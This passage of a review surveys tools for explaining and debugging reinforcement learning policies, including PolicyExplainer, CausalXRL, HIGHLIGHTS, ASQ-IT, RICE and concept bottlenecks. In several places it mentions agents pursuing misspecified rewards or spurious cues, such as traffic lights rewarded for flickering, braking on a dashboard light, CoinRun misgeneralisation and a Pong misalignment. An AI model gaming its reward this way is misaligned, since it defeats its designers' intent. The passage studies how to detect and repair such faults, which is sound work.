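*Causal Support* (Kale, Wu and Hullman, 2021) tested whether people notice such mistakes when they can regroup and filter the data themselves. Online participants judged whether a treatment protected against a disease, using data on how many people had received the treatment, carried a gene that causes the disease, and fallen ill.

Each participant used one of five displays: a table of numbers, an array of icons, a bar chart, bars that they could regroup, or linked bars that they could filter by clicking. They made 16 judgements and completed two attention checks. The data sets combined four strengths of treatment, including none, with sample sizes of 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,500. For each data set, participants saw two causal graphs, one in which the treatment had an effect and one in which it didn't, and split 100 votes between them.

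Kale and colleagues compared the log ratio of votes with the log odds from Bayesian inference on the same data. Suppose each graph comes with exact probabilities, the viewer starts with no preference, and 100 cases make a treatment effect twice as likely as no effect. The viewer should then split the votes about 67 to 33. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the treatment effect should get about 99.9 of the 100 votes.

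Participants tended to respond too little to sample size. They also responded more to evidence against a treatment effect than to evidence for one. Filtering could make them more sensitive to the evidence, but no display reliably did better than the table of numbers. The main findings held in a second experiment, in which participants divided their votes among four explanations to detect a confounding relationship. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024) points out that most visual tools for causal analysis are built on the assumption that visualisation helps, and that the poor results for charts conflict with this assumption.

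Kale and colleagues liken filtering to an intervention, but the two give the same result only if nothing else influences both the filtered variable and the outcome. Filtering the driving data for frames with the light on selects exactly the frames in the misleading tall bar. Drawing a loop around points in Vizarel has the same limitation. Both actions can help a practitioner form a hypothesis, but testing it requires changing something and rerunning the policy.

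These participants were untrained, and practitioners may do better, but the results suggest two simple improvements to debugging tools. A tool could print the number of recorded cases beside every comparison. It could also ask the user to list the rival explanations and then show how the agent would behave under each one. On the treasure grid, for example, it could show that an agent with a low discount factor will take the large treasure once it is close enough, whereas one with clipped rewards won't.

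### PolicyExplainer's answers to "why", "why not" and "when"

PolicyExplainer lets users ask about an action and draws the answer. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (*Why?*, 2021) designed it for people with no expertise in reinforcement learning and tested it with ten students and three HIV researchers. Its eight linked panels include a map of states coloured by action, a view of the trajectory from any chosen state, and, for each state, a row of boxes shaded by the expected return of each action.

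The answers come from a decision tree that Mishra and colleagues train to reproduce the policy's action in each state. Every path through the tree is a rule, such as "if the taxi is north of the passenger, move south".

- **Why?** The user clicks on the chosen action, and the software shows the rule that applies in that state.
- **Why not?** The user drags from the chosen action to another one. The software finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action and shows the rules for both.
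- **When?** The user clicks on an action's icon to see the three rules for it that cover the most states.

The software draws each state feature as a horizontal line. It shows a rule as a coloured band running through the features the rule uses, which are labelled with their values. The band is thicker where more states satisfy the conditions up to that point. In a "why not" answer, two bands run together through any conditions the rules share and separate where the rules differ.

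In one example, a robot on a four-by-four grid has to bring two boxes to a goal. It can carry both at once, but its policy is to fetch them one at a time. An imagined user, Gary, notices in the trajectory view that the robot passes over a box without picking it up. He asks why it moved east instead, and the answer shows that it moves east when it has room for only one more box. He then asks when it picks boxes up, and learns that it picks one up only when it is carrying nothing.

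Gary now knows the policy's rule but not what caused it. The published rewards include 20 points for picking up a box and no penalty for carrying two. A practitioner might suspect that the robot rarely tried carrying two boxes during training, but would need the training records to check.

PolicyExplainer might also have made this behaviour hard to find. It lists states in order of criticality, which is the expected return of the best action minus the average over all actions:

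C(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − (1/N) Σ_a Q(s, a)

where N is the number of actions. This ranks a state highly if a random action would be costly there. By the agent's estimates, picking up the second box was only slightly worse than moving on, and an odd choice between two nearly equal actions adds little to the score. Gary found it by watching the trajectory.

The tree agrees with the policy in at least 99% of states. The robot's task has 10,368 states, according to Mishra and colleagues, so the rules could give an action that differs from the policy's in up to about 100 of them. A "when" answer shows only the three most common rules, so it is most likely to leave out rare situations. A practitioner looking for an unusual failure would want to see the rarest rules as well.

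For the robot, the tree covers every possible state, so an irrelevant feature can't easily stand in for a relevant one. For an HIV treatment task with continuous measurements, Mishra and colleagues kept only 568 states. Features may be correlated in a sample like that, and the tree could then use one that the policy ignores. A practitioner can check whether the policy uses a feature by changing that feature and running the policy.

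### CausalXRL's live graph

CausalXRL's browser tool shows the game board, a slider for moving through the episode, and the local causal model for the current step. Users can also click the board to edit it. Any graph for an edited board would come from the trees fitted to old recordings, so it would be a prediction about the edited game, not the result of playing it.

In the published graph, blue nodes stand for the agent's units and red nodes for the opponent's. Green arrows have positive weights and red arrows have negative ones. Red therefore has two meanings, and people with red-green colour blindness may struggle to tell the arrows apart. The arrow from blue Ranged units to blue Heavies has a weight of −0.88, and the arrow in the other direction has a weight of −0.55.

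Zhang and colleagues showed the tool to eight experienced strategy-game players, one of whom initially found this pair of arrows hard to understand. A negative arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies suggests that the Ranged units destroy the Heavies, but this pair links two kinds of unit on the same side, which don't attack each other. After the experimenter explained the arrows, the expert accepted that they showed a production trade-off, in which having more of one kind goes with adding fewer of the other.

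The signs of the two effects are enough to show that the loop is a trade-off and not a contradiction, though the expert then remarked that users need to compare the sizes to see this. The sizes are easy to misinterpret because each weight is for an increase of one standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for Ranged units and 1 for Heavies. If the effects are proportional, each extra Ranged unit has an effect of −0.44 and each extra Heavy −0.55, so the arrow with the smaller weight has the larger effect per unit. A sentence beside each arrow, such as "with two more Ranged units than average, the agent tends to add fewer Heavies", would make both the meaning and the scale clear.

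### What the graph leaves out

Zhang and colleagues hide elapsed game time and its arrows in the local graph to avoid misinterpretation, although the model uses this variable. This is reasonable when the viewer is studying strategy, because arrows from game time to half the units would clutter the graph and explain little.

When debugging, a practitioner may need to see the effect of time. Suppose an agent builds a Barracks at step 300 whatever its opponent does. An arrow from time to Barracks would reveal this, but the tool would hide that arrow, so the practitioner would see no cause for the Barracks, or only its weaker causes. A switch to show time as a cause would serve both purposes.

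The graph also doesn't show uncertainty. Each arrow is based on the average of many samples of the effect, so an effect whose middle 95% of samples run from 0.01 to 0.69 looks the same as one whose samples run from 0.34 to 0.36. An expert who sees only the local graph has no reason to doubt the two arrows in the production trade-off, even though the strictest threshold removes both from the global graph.

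The software already has the samples, so it could draw uncertain arrows with dashes or show the range when the user points at one. Showing how many recorded steps resemble each side of the comparison would also help, since the trees return a value even when there are none. These additions may not be enough, because people in Kale and colleagues' experiments gave sample size too little weight even though every display showed it.

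Larger graphs would make all of this harder to see. Zhang and colleagues doubt that their method is ready for hundreds of variables, citing both display and computation. With 200 features, there would be 39,800 possible arrows, and even if only one in twenty passed the test, the screen would have to show 1,990. *DREAMS* (2026), which describes modelling software for design research, cites evidence that crossing lines and poor organisation make graphs significantly harder to understand. According to the paper, layout is especially important for causal models because readers have to trace the direction of each influence.

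A practical alternative is to show only the features that lead to the one the practitioner is asking about, and keep them in place as the slider moves so that changes in the arrows stand out. But a partial graph can also mislead. If the cooling agent's graph included fan power and rack temperature but left out the weather, a practitioner might see that the racks are warmest when the fans run hardest and conclude that the fans heat them.

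## Asking questions and answering them fast enough

Any graph or summary that fits on a screen leaves something out, and its designer can't know in advance what a particular practitioner will need. An alternative is to let practitioners ask their own questions. Those questions then need a precise form, and the software has to answer them before the practitioner loses track of the problem or the policy changes.

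### The case for a conversation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also explain things in conversation, adapting the explanation to what the listener seems to believe.

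Suppose someone asks why the data centre's fans ran hard at three in the morning. If they mean "and not at noon", the answer may be that electricity is cheaper at night. If they mean "when they could have been idling", the answer may be that the thermometer read 5 °C too high. The designer of a fixed explanation has to guess which comparison the practitioner has in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that naming the alternative makes a question easier to answer, because the answer has to cover only the differences between the two cases.

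This research is mostly about everyday explanations between people. It gives good reason to let users choose the comparison, but it doesn't show that doing so helps engineers find faults faster.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) goes further and proposes "evaluative AI", which it explains by imagining two friends who give advice. Bluster always says which decision is right and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most explanation tools resemble Bluster and should resemble Prudence.

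On the treasure grid, a Bluster-like debugging tool would display one diagnosis, such as a low discount factor, with reasons to accept it. With a Prudence-like tool, the practitioner would propose the low discount factor, see which runs do and don't fit it, and then do the same for clipped rewards.

Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but preferences are weak evidence about performance.

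Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with substantial consequences, where people have time to explore. Debugging usually fits that description. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) report decision-support experiments in which showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis led to more accurate decisions than giving them recommendations. Participants relied less on the software overall, but were slightly more likely to disregard it when it was right.

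### HIGHLIGHTS and its rule for choosing states

A practitioner can't ask a good question about a policy they have never watched, and watching every run takes too long. A policy summary shortens the job by selecting a few clips automatically. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a method that later studies still use as a baseline, including *From Actions to Words* (2025). HIGHLIGHTS scores each state much as PolicyExplainer does, but compares the best action with the worst instead of the average:

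I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

If a car's estimates of the return are 9 for staying in its lane, 8 for moving left and −20 for moving right into a barrier, the importance is 29. On an empty road, with estimates of 9, 8.9 and 8.8, the importance is only 0.2.

The software runs the agent and keeps the clips around the highest-scoring states. When the summary is full, a new clip replaces the least important one. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips. Each clip had 40 states, ten of which came after the important one. They also required a gap between clips so the same moment would not appear twice.

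The summary can still fill up with similar scenes. Suppose it holds a close encounter with a ghost, scored 30, and a chance to eat a power pellet, scored 12. If another ghost encounter scores 25, the basic method replaces the pellet scene with it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary, so it would discard the new, lower-scoring ghost encounter and keep the pellet scene.

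In Amir and Amir's first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a run, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than the basic one only when people compared the two agents closest in ability.

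Finding out what is wrong with an agent is harder than choosing the better of two agents, and the importance rule has several weaknesses when used to find faults. In the barrier example, the score is high because of an action the agent would never take, so the clip may show an easy decision. As with PolicyExplainer's ranking, a serious fault can also have a low score at every step. If the cooling agent always runs the fans slightly too hard, each decision wastes little electricity and none appears in the summary, although the annual bill may be large.

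As with COViz, the score depends on the agent's own judgement. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise states that people would consider important, such as the edge of a pit if it has never learned that pits are harmful.

Summaries can also hide a difference between two versions of a policy. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states that both consider important, so their summaries look similar even if one agent is much better overall. A practitioner who compares summaries from before and after a repair could miss its effect. Selecting states where the two versions choose different actions would be more useful.

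### Turning a question into a search

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user decide which clips to see. The software first runs the agent many times and stores the trajectories. It then labels every frame with true-or-false statements, called predicates, such as "the agent is in lane 1" or "the agent is behind another car". A domain expert chooses the predicates and writes a short function to compute each one from the raw state.

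In pilot studies, participants wrote questions in their own words, but many were too vague for software to interpret. One participant asked for clips in which "the Frog takes time before jumping on a log", without saying how much time. The final interface therefore uses drop-down menus for the first frame, the last frame and a constraint on what happens in between. For the motorway simulation, the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

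Suppose a user wants to see how the agent gets from lane 1 to lane 4 when it starts behind another car and doesn't stay behind one. They select "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and "behind" as a condition that changes. The software translates this into temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences:

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point in the clip" and G means "from then on". The first part describes the opening frame. The second requires at least one frame where the agent is not behind a car. The last part means that the clip ends in lane 4, because clips are finite.

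The software then converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the frames in order and keeps track of how much of the query they satisfy. On an invented trajectory, the search would go like this:

| Frame | Lane | Behind a car? | Progress of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Waiting for a start |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | Start found |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Start found |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | Start found |
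| 5 | 3 | No | No longer behind a car |
| 6 | 4 | No | Query satisfied |

Frame 6 is the end of a match. To find the beginning, a reversed automaton reads backwards from frame 6 until it reaches a frame that could have started the clip, in this case frame 3. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search resumes at frame 7. Because the software reads each frame at most twice, the search time grows only in proportion to the length of the recordings. The software also discards very long clips, since they may contain a lot of unrelated behaviour between the right start and end.

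The clip may not show what the user had in mind. They might have wanted to see the agent overtake, but the condition "no longer behind a car" is also true if the other car pulls away, or if the agent moves into an empty lane. A user who notices this can refine the query.

### Can people use the menus?

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online, without requiring any knowledge of logic, and excluded two who finished unusually fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched a video to the query that could have produced it, a description to a query, or a query to a description. Each question had four options, so guessing would have been right about 25% of the time.

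About 90% of participants answered correctly on four of the six questions, and they did better than chance on the other two. Two misunderstandings accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people confused "behind" with "in front of", while others didn't understand the constraints and mostly ignored them. Participants rated the system as effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and several wanted fewer options. They also asked for others, such as the agent's speed and its distance from other cars.

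These results show that people can learn to read the queries. They are weaker evidence that people can write them, because participants chose from four ready-made answers. Debugging also requires the user to think of the right question.

The software can help by asking the questions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes earlier lessons in which people watch demonstrations of a robot's policy and take short tests. Those who answer incorrectly may receive more of both. A debugging tool could similarly ask the practitioner to predict the agent's next move. A wrong prediction would reveal a misconception that the practitioner would not have thought to ask about. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using ASQ-IT to explore specific behaviour.

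### What stored clips leave open

ASQ-IT retrieves clips of what has already happened. It doesn't change a state or force an action, so the clips show only association. If the agent brakes in every clip that starts in lane 2, the lane may be the cause, or lane 2 may have been busier.

Users can also mistake a query for a command. While using ASQ-IT to look for a planted fault, one graduate student asked for clips with a particular end point to challenge the agent to reach it. The experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips that satisfy the query, so the student would never see the agent try to reach that end point and fail.

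An empty query result is ambiguous. If no clip shows the agent moving from lane 1 to lane 4 behind a car, the agent may avoid that move, or it may never have been in lane 1 behind a car. Rerunning the query without the end condition distinguishes these cases. If 300 clips begin with the agent in lane 1 behind a car and none ends in lane 4, the agent had many opportunities to make the move and didn't.

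Rare behaviour is easy to miss even when it is in the library. In the fault-finding study, the interface showed at most four matching clips at a time, chosen at random. If the agent swerves dangerously in 10% of the matching clips, there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four shows it. Counting how many of the matching clips contain a particular event would take little extra computation.

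The library contains only situations that arose in the simulations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy summary that uses a separate exploratory policy to reach states that did not occur in training, then lets the agent take over. Adding recordings of such runs to ASQ-IT's library would let users ask how the agent behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

### Three meanings of "real time"

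Developers of explanation tools often aim to answer questions in real time. How fast that is depends on whether the user is exploring a finished recording, watching a policy train, or supervising a deployed policy. These situations also allow different amounts of preparation.

| Situation | What sets the deadline | What software can prepare | What makes an answer out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The user's patience | Labelled clips, fitted models, saved simulator states, likely "why not" answers | Retraining the policy |
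| Training | The next changes to the policy | Fixed test states, translated queries, models of the environment | Continued training |
| Deployment | The next decision | Rules for common situations, a simulator that can start from the current state | A change in the environment or the policy |

ASQ-IT is designed for replay. Over ten queries, it took an average of 1.155 seconds to turn the formula into an automaton, 0.191 seconds to search the library and 0.391 seconds to produce the video. The total, about 1.7 seconds, is quick enough for a conversation.

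Two-thirds of the wait comes from building the automaton, which depends on the query but not on the policy. At the average speed, software could build the automata for all 30,000 motorway queries in advance in under ten hours. Each query would then take about 0.6 seconds, and the automata would still be valid after the policy is retrained. This would be impractical for the frog-crossing game Frogger, because the menus allow almost 11 billion queries and building their automata would take about 400 years on one processor.

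A car that makes ten decisions a second will have made 17 more by the time an answer that takes 1.7 seconds appears. A more realistic approach for a system this fast is to record what the policy saw and did and answer questions afterwards. A cooling agent that adjusts the fans every five minutes leaves ample time to answer, but its explanations can still become outdated. Clips recorded in summer may be of little use for explaining how it behaves in winter, even if nobody has changed the policy.

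### What a "why not" question costs

Retrieving a clip is cheap because the agent has already acted. Finding out what would have happened after another action requires new simulations. Suppose the software tries five alternatives, runs each one 100 times to average out chance, and follows each run for 50 steps:

5 × 100 × 50 = 25,000 steps

A simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second finishes 25,000 steps in 2.5 seconds. One that runs 30 steps a second, like a video game that can't be sped up, needs about 14 minutes. The same tool could be fast enough for a conversation in the first environment but almost unusable in the second. The cooling agent would also make two or three decisions in those 14 minutes.

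Asking about a single alternative, such as "Why didn't you brake?", reduces the number of steps to 5,000. That takes half a second on the fast simulator and just under three minutes on the slow one, if the results of the agent's own action are already available. Lipton's observation that such questions are easier to answer also applies to computation.

The software can also display an early estimate and refine it. If the return has a standard deviation of 10 across runs, its average has a standard error of 3.2 after ten runs and 1 after 100. Ten runs of one alternative take about 17 seconds on the slow simulator, and they are enough to establish that braking was better if it would have improved the return by 20. If the improvement is only 1, even 100 runs will not be enough, and the display should make this clear.

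Preparing the answers in advance removes the wait but may waste a lot of computation. Testing five alternatives at every step of a 1,000-step episode requires 25 million simulated steps, which would take about 42 minutes on the fast simulator and almost ten days on the slow one. Testing only the 20 most important steps would take less than five hours on the slow simulator, so it could run overnight. The HIGHLIGHTS score could select those steps, but the practitioner might ask about one it leaves out.

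Preparation also saves time only if the policy stays the same for long enough. In the bike-sharing experiments, the generator took 16 hours to train, so it would save time over the slower searches only after 300 to 1,650 questions. A practitioner who retrains the policy every day would probably do better with a search.

### Explaining a policy that is still learning

An explanation computed during training may describe a policy that no longer exists. Suppose the training software collects 10,000 steps a second and updates the policy every 2,000 steps. If we ignore the time the updates take, the policy changes five times a second, or about eight times during one ASQ-IT query. A few updates may make little difference, but the stored clips could be thousands of updates old.

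The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the policy, answer questions about the copy, and label each answer with the training step it came from. Before relying on an old answer, the practitioner can run the current policy on the states in that answer and check whether it still chooses the same actions. This check takes a fraction of a second because it needs no simulation, but it can't confirm predictions about what happens later, which also depend on the policy's behaviour in other states.

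Amir and Amir say that HIGHLIGHTS could run during training without adding overhead, because it processes states as the agent encounters them. But the importance scores would come from different versions of the agent. If a decision scores 40 under an early version and 10 under a later one, the early clip could stay in the summary long after the agent has stopped behaving that way. Starting a new summary at every saved copy would avoid this. Early summaries may still be poor, because a barely trained agent has inaccurate estimates.

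Some recent tools track how a policy develops. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) represents the agent's behaviour as logical rules and measures an "activation rate" for each action during training. In one case, the rate for loading an object rose sharply while the rates for movement stayed almost constant, which a single reward curve can't show. The rules also settled before the reward curve did, so a practitioner who sees them settle on bad behaviour could stop the run early. However, the paper also finds that policies can keep changing after the reward curve levels off.

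*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) tracks how value estimates, their errors and the choice of past experiences for training shape the preferences of cyber security agents as they learn. The paper argues that a conventional explanation can identify what drives a decision at one moment but not how the agent came to prefer it. That history could help with a fault such as missing exploration, where the cause is what the agent never tried. *UNIPO* (2026) is an interactive web tool for the algorithms that fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning. It links changes during training to the formula the algorithm optimises, so it is better suited to learning how these algorithms work than to finding out why a particular policy fails.

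The most ambitious of these projects uses its explanations to change the training. Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *REVEAL-IT*, train agents on household tasks, such as heating an egg in a microwave, by having them practise smaller sub-tasks. The software draws the policy network as a diagram and marks the weights that have changed. A second network learns to predict from these changes how much the agent has improved:

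P = R(task, π_t) − R(task, π_{t−1})

where R is the expected return on a sub-task and π_t is the policy after update t. An explainer then selects the smallest-looking part of the diagram that still supports the prediction, and the software favours the sub-tasks from which it expects the most progress. Early in training, the agent practised finding and picking up objects more often. As it mastered these skills, the software shifted towards others.

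The resulting agent completed 80% of tasks, compared with 4% for a standard algorithm and 91% for people. The choice of explainer seems to matter, since replacing it with either of two existing ones reduced the success rate to 64% or 52%. In six simpler control environments, adding the method to three algorithms improved the score in 11 of 18 cases, with 10% to 20% less training.

Higher scores don't show that the diagram helps anyone understand the agent, because the software adjusts the training without a person reading the diagram. The diagram highlights weights that changed a lot and compares them with the units that are active when the agent performs the task, but this doesn't test whether those weights or units affect the agent's action.

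## Turning a diagnosis into a changed policy

A practitioner who suspects a cause can change the reward, the training situations, the agent's inputs, individual decisions, or the network's weights. If a sensor or motor has failed, the policy may not need to change. It helps to know which change suits which fault, because a poorly matched change can still remove the symptom for a while.

| Fault | Repair | Change that may only hide the fault |
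|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights earn reward for each passing vehicle | Reward shorter queues and retrain | Stop the lights from changing too often |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | Restore 0.99 and retrain | Increase the large treasure's reward |
| Cooling agent trained only in summer | Add winter weather to the training | Cap the fan power in winter |
| Thermometer reads 5 °C too high | Recalibrate the thermometer | Retrain on the faulty readings |
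| Driving network brakes in response to the dashboard light | Hide the light and retrain | Force braking when a pedestrian is close |
| Fan ignores some commands | Mend the fan | Retrain the agent to compensate |

The table omits direct edits to the weights because they require evidence about the network's internals, like the evidence Taufeeque and colleagues had when they strengthened their Sokoban agent's plans.

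### How a change can hide a fault

The agent with a discount factor of 0.3 takes a small treasure two steps away, with a discounted value of 0.3, instead of a large one four steps away, with a discounted value of 0.27. A practitioner who thinks the large treasure's reward is too low might double it to 20. This raises its discounted value to 0.54, and after retraining, the agent takes the large one.

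This change removes the symptom only in this layout. With the large treasure five steps away, its discounted value is 0.16 and the agent chooses the small one again. Restoring the discount factor to 0.99 would fix the problem at every distance on the grid. Someone who reran the policy only in the original layout would not see the difference between the two changes.

Changing the reward also changes the score. Once a large treasure is worth 20, any policy that collects one scores higher, even if its behaviour has not changed. The practitioner therefore needs a separate measure that stays fixed. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark that scores each repair in a copy of the environment that whoever makes the repair cannot alter.

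### When the policy is sound but its actions fail

If the fans in the data centre turn slowly when the policy commands full power, the racks overheat and the policy looks at fault. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines the problem of finding such failures. The practitioner has the policy, a simulator of the healthy system and a record of what happened. A function scores from 0 to 1 how consistent the record is with the policy's actions having worked normally. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, a diagnosis is needed. The diagnosis identifies the action that failed and may also include the state in which it failed.

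A fault is easy to identify when the agent's moves involve no randomness. If the policy chooses "up" on the treasure grid and the agent moves left, that one step is enough. If the floor is slippery and the agent slides sideways on 20% of its moves, one sideways move is only weak evidence of a fault. If "up" goes wrong eight times out of ten, the evidence is much stronger, because an agent without a fault would do that badly only about once in 13,000 sets of ten moves. Intermittent faults and records with missing steps make faults even harder to identify.

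How much the practitioner needs to know depends on the repair. If they know only that "up" is broken, they can replace the faulty part. If they also know that "up" now moves the agent left, they can instead retrain the policy to compensate, although the retrained policy would go the wrong way once the part is repaired.

Natan and colleagues also provide recorded runs from seven standard environments, including CartPole and Pong. In these runs, the software replaces the policy's action with another, either at every step or with a set probability. The paper defines the problem and supplies test data but doesn't offer an algorithm for solving it. A practitioner can still make the basic comparison before blaming the policy, by logging the commanded action, the executed action and the next state the simulator predicts.

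### Asking people to fill gaps in a reward

Some rewards are wrong because nobody specified part of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that infer a reward from human demonstrations, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose someone guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee over a table. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't thinking about it.

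The paper expresses this ambiguity in a formula for the probability that a person gives a demonstration τ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here φ_i(τ) measures a feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop, θ_i is how much the person values that feature, and β_i is how consistently they attended to it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects the probability, so if β_i is zero, the person's demonstrations don't depend on how much they care about the laptop.

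The method first uses a language model to remove features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. It then looks for features that vary widely between the person's demonstrations. To infer which features the person most probably neglected, it compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations where the simulated person either attends to the feature or ignores it. The robot names a neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The method then learns the reward, relying mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest.

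In simulations, demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five corrections. Using this method to choose which features to correct generally recovered the reward faster than choosing them at random.

Merker and colleagues then tested the robot's request on 12 people with a real Franka robot arm. Everyone worked under three conditions, in an order balanced across participants:

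- With no guidance, the robot simply asked for a demonstration.
- In the rollout condition, the robot first performed the movement that it currently rated best.
- In the explanation condition, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from the laptop, for a total of 216. They knew all four goals of the task in advance, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tests only how people respond to a correct diagnosis.

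For each participant, the researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and learned a reward from them. They then measured the true reward of the movements chosen using the learned reward. A change of 1 would equal the difference between the worst available movement and the best.

| | No guidance | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in true reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
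| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The gain in reward was statistically significant but only about 2% of the range. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and people did not clearly prefer them. Some who preferred the rollout said it was easier to correct a movement they could see.

The advantage in reward also depends on how the software used the demonstrations. It gave extra weight to the named feature only in the explanation condition, because only that condition gave reason to assume that people were attending to that feature. Without this weighting, the result in the explanation condition fell to −0.017, about the same as in the others. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by providing the software with information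 about what the demonstrator was thinking about. If so, asking people afterwards what they had focused on might achieve something similar, although people in the rollout condition often focused on the wrong feature.

Participants kept almost the same average distance from the laptop with the robot's explanation (0.380 on the study's scale) as without guidance (0.378), but individual distances varied more than twice as much with the explanation. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. A tool that names a faulty variable should also make clear what information about it the user needs to provide. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

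These scores measure how well the learned reward selects movements. They don't show that a robot retrained on that reward would perform better. A practitioner would still have to run the retrained robot to check that.

### Choosing where the agent practises

If the reward is right but the agent keeps failing at the same point, more practice there may help. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, automate the choice of where to practise. They train a second network, called a mask, which decides at each step whether to keep the policy's action or replace it with a random one. The mask receives

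R′ = R + αm

where R is the ordinary reward, m is 1 if the mask replaces the action and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a small bonus. The mask therefore learns to replace actions that make little difference to the reward. Steps where it usually keeps the policy's action count as critical.

Training then continues in a simulator. Part of the time, the software runs the policy, finds the most critical step and restarts the agent from there. Otherwise, the agent starts in the usual place. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states encourages the agent to explore. The table compares the resulting rewards with those of three simpler methods.

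| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE with randomly chosen states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |

Training only from critical states made the driving and network-defence agents perform worse than before. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which an agent adapts to a few situations at the expense of others. Starting some training rounds from ordinary states avoided much of this decline, and the best results came when a quarter or half of the rounds started from a critical state.

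Choosing states with the mask rather than at random raised RICE's scores by about 5 points in driving and 6 in network defence. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the mask made almost no difference, and ordinary further training did about as well as RICE. The driving results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 1.65 to 3.10.

The way the mask scores steps can make it miss serious faults when debugging. An earlier method, StateMask, penalises the mask for changing the total reward in either direction. Cheng and colleagues instead train it to keep the reward high, on the assumption that random actions are never better on average than the policy's own. A serious fault can violate that assumption. If a car always steers into a barrier at one junction, a random action there would be better, so the mask would learn to replace the policy's action and would score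 that step as unimportant. Training might then restart somewhere else, although the steps leading up to the junction could still score highly.

RICE also keeps the original reward, so it can't repair a traffic-light controller whose reward encourages flickering signals. Because it starts from states the policy has already visited, it would never have produced CoinRun levels with the coin in a new place. Someone who knows why an agent fails can add the missing situation to training directly, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

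### Removing a misleading input

For the brake light, the simplest repair is to hide the dashboard and retrain. Hiding the cue is harder when it is scattered across thousands of pixels or nobody has thought to look for it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents policies that first convert the scene into readable concepts, including relations between objects, and then choose an action from those concepts. An expert can inspect the concepts behind a decision and use them to restrict the policy's behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues report that this let them find and correct a previously unknown misalignment in agents that play Pong.

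Removing a concept works only if no other concept carries the same information. Suppose a driving policy chooses from a list that includes "dashboard light on" and "car has just slowed down". If the practitioner removes the light and retrains, the policy could learn to brake whenever the car is already braking, and the fault would return in a different form. Removing too much is also a problem, because hiding the whole dashboard hides the speedometer, which a good driver needs.

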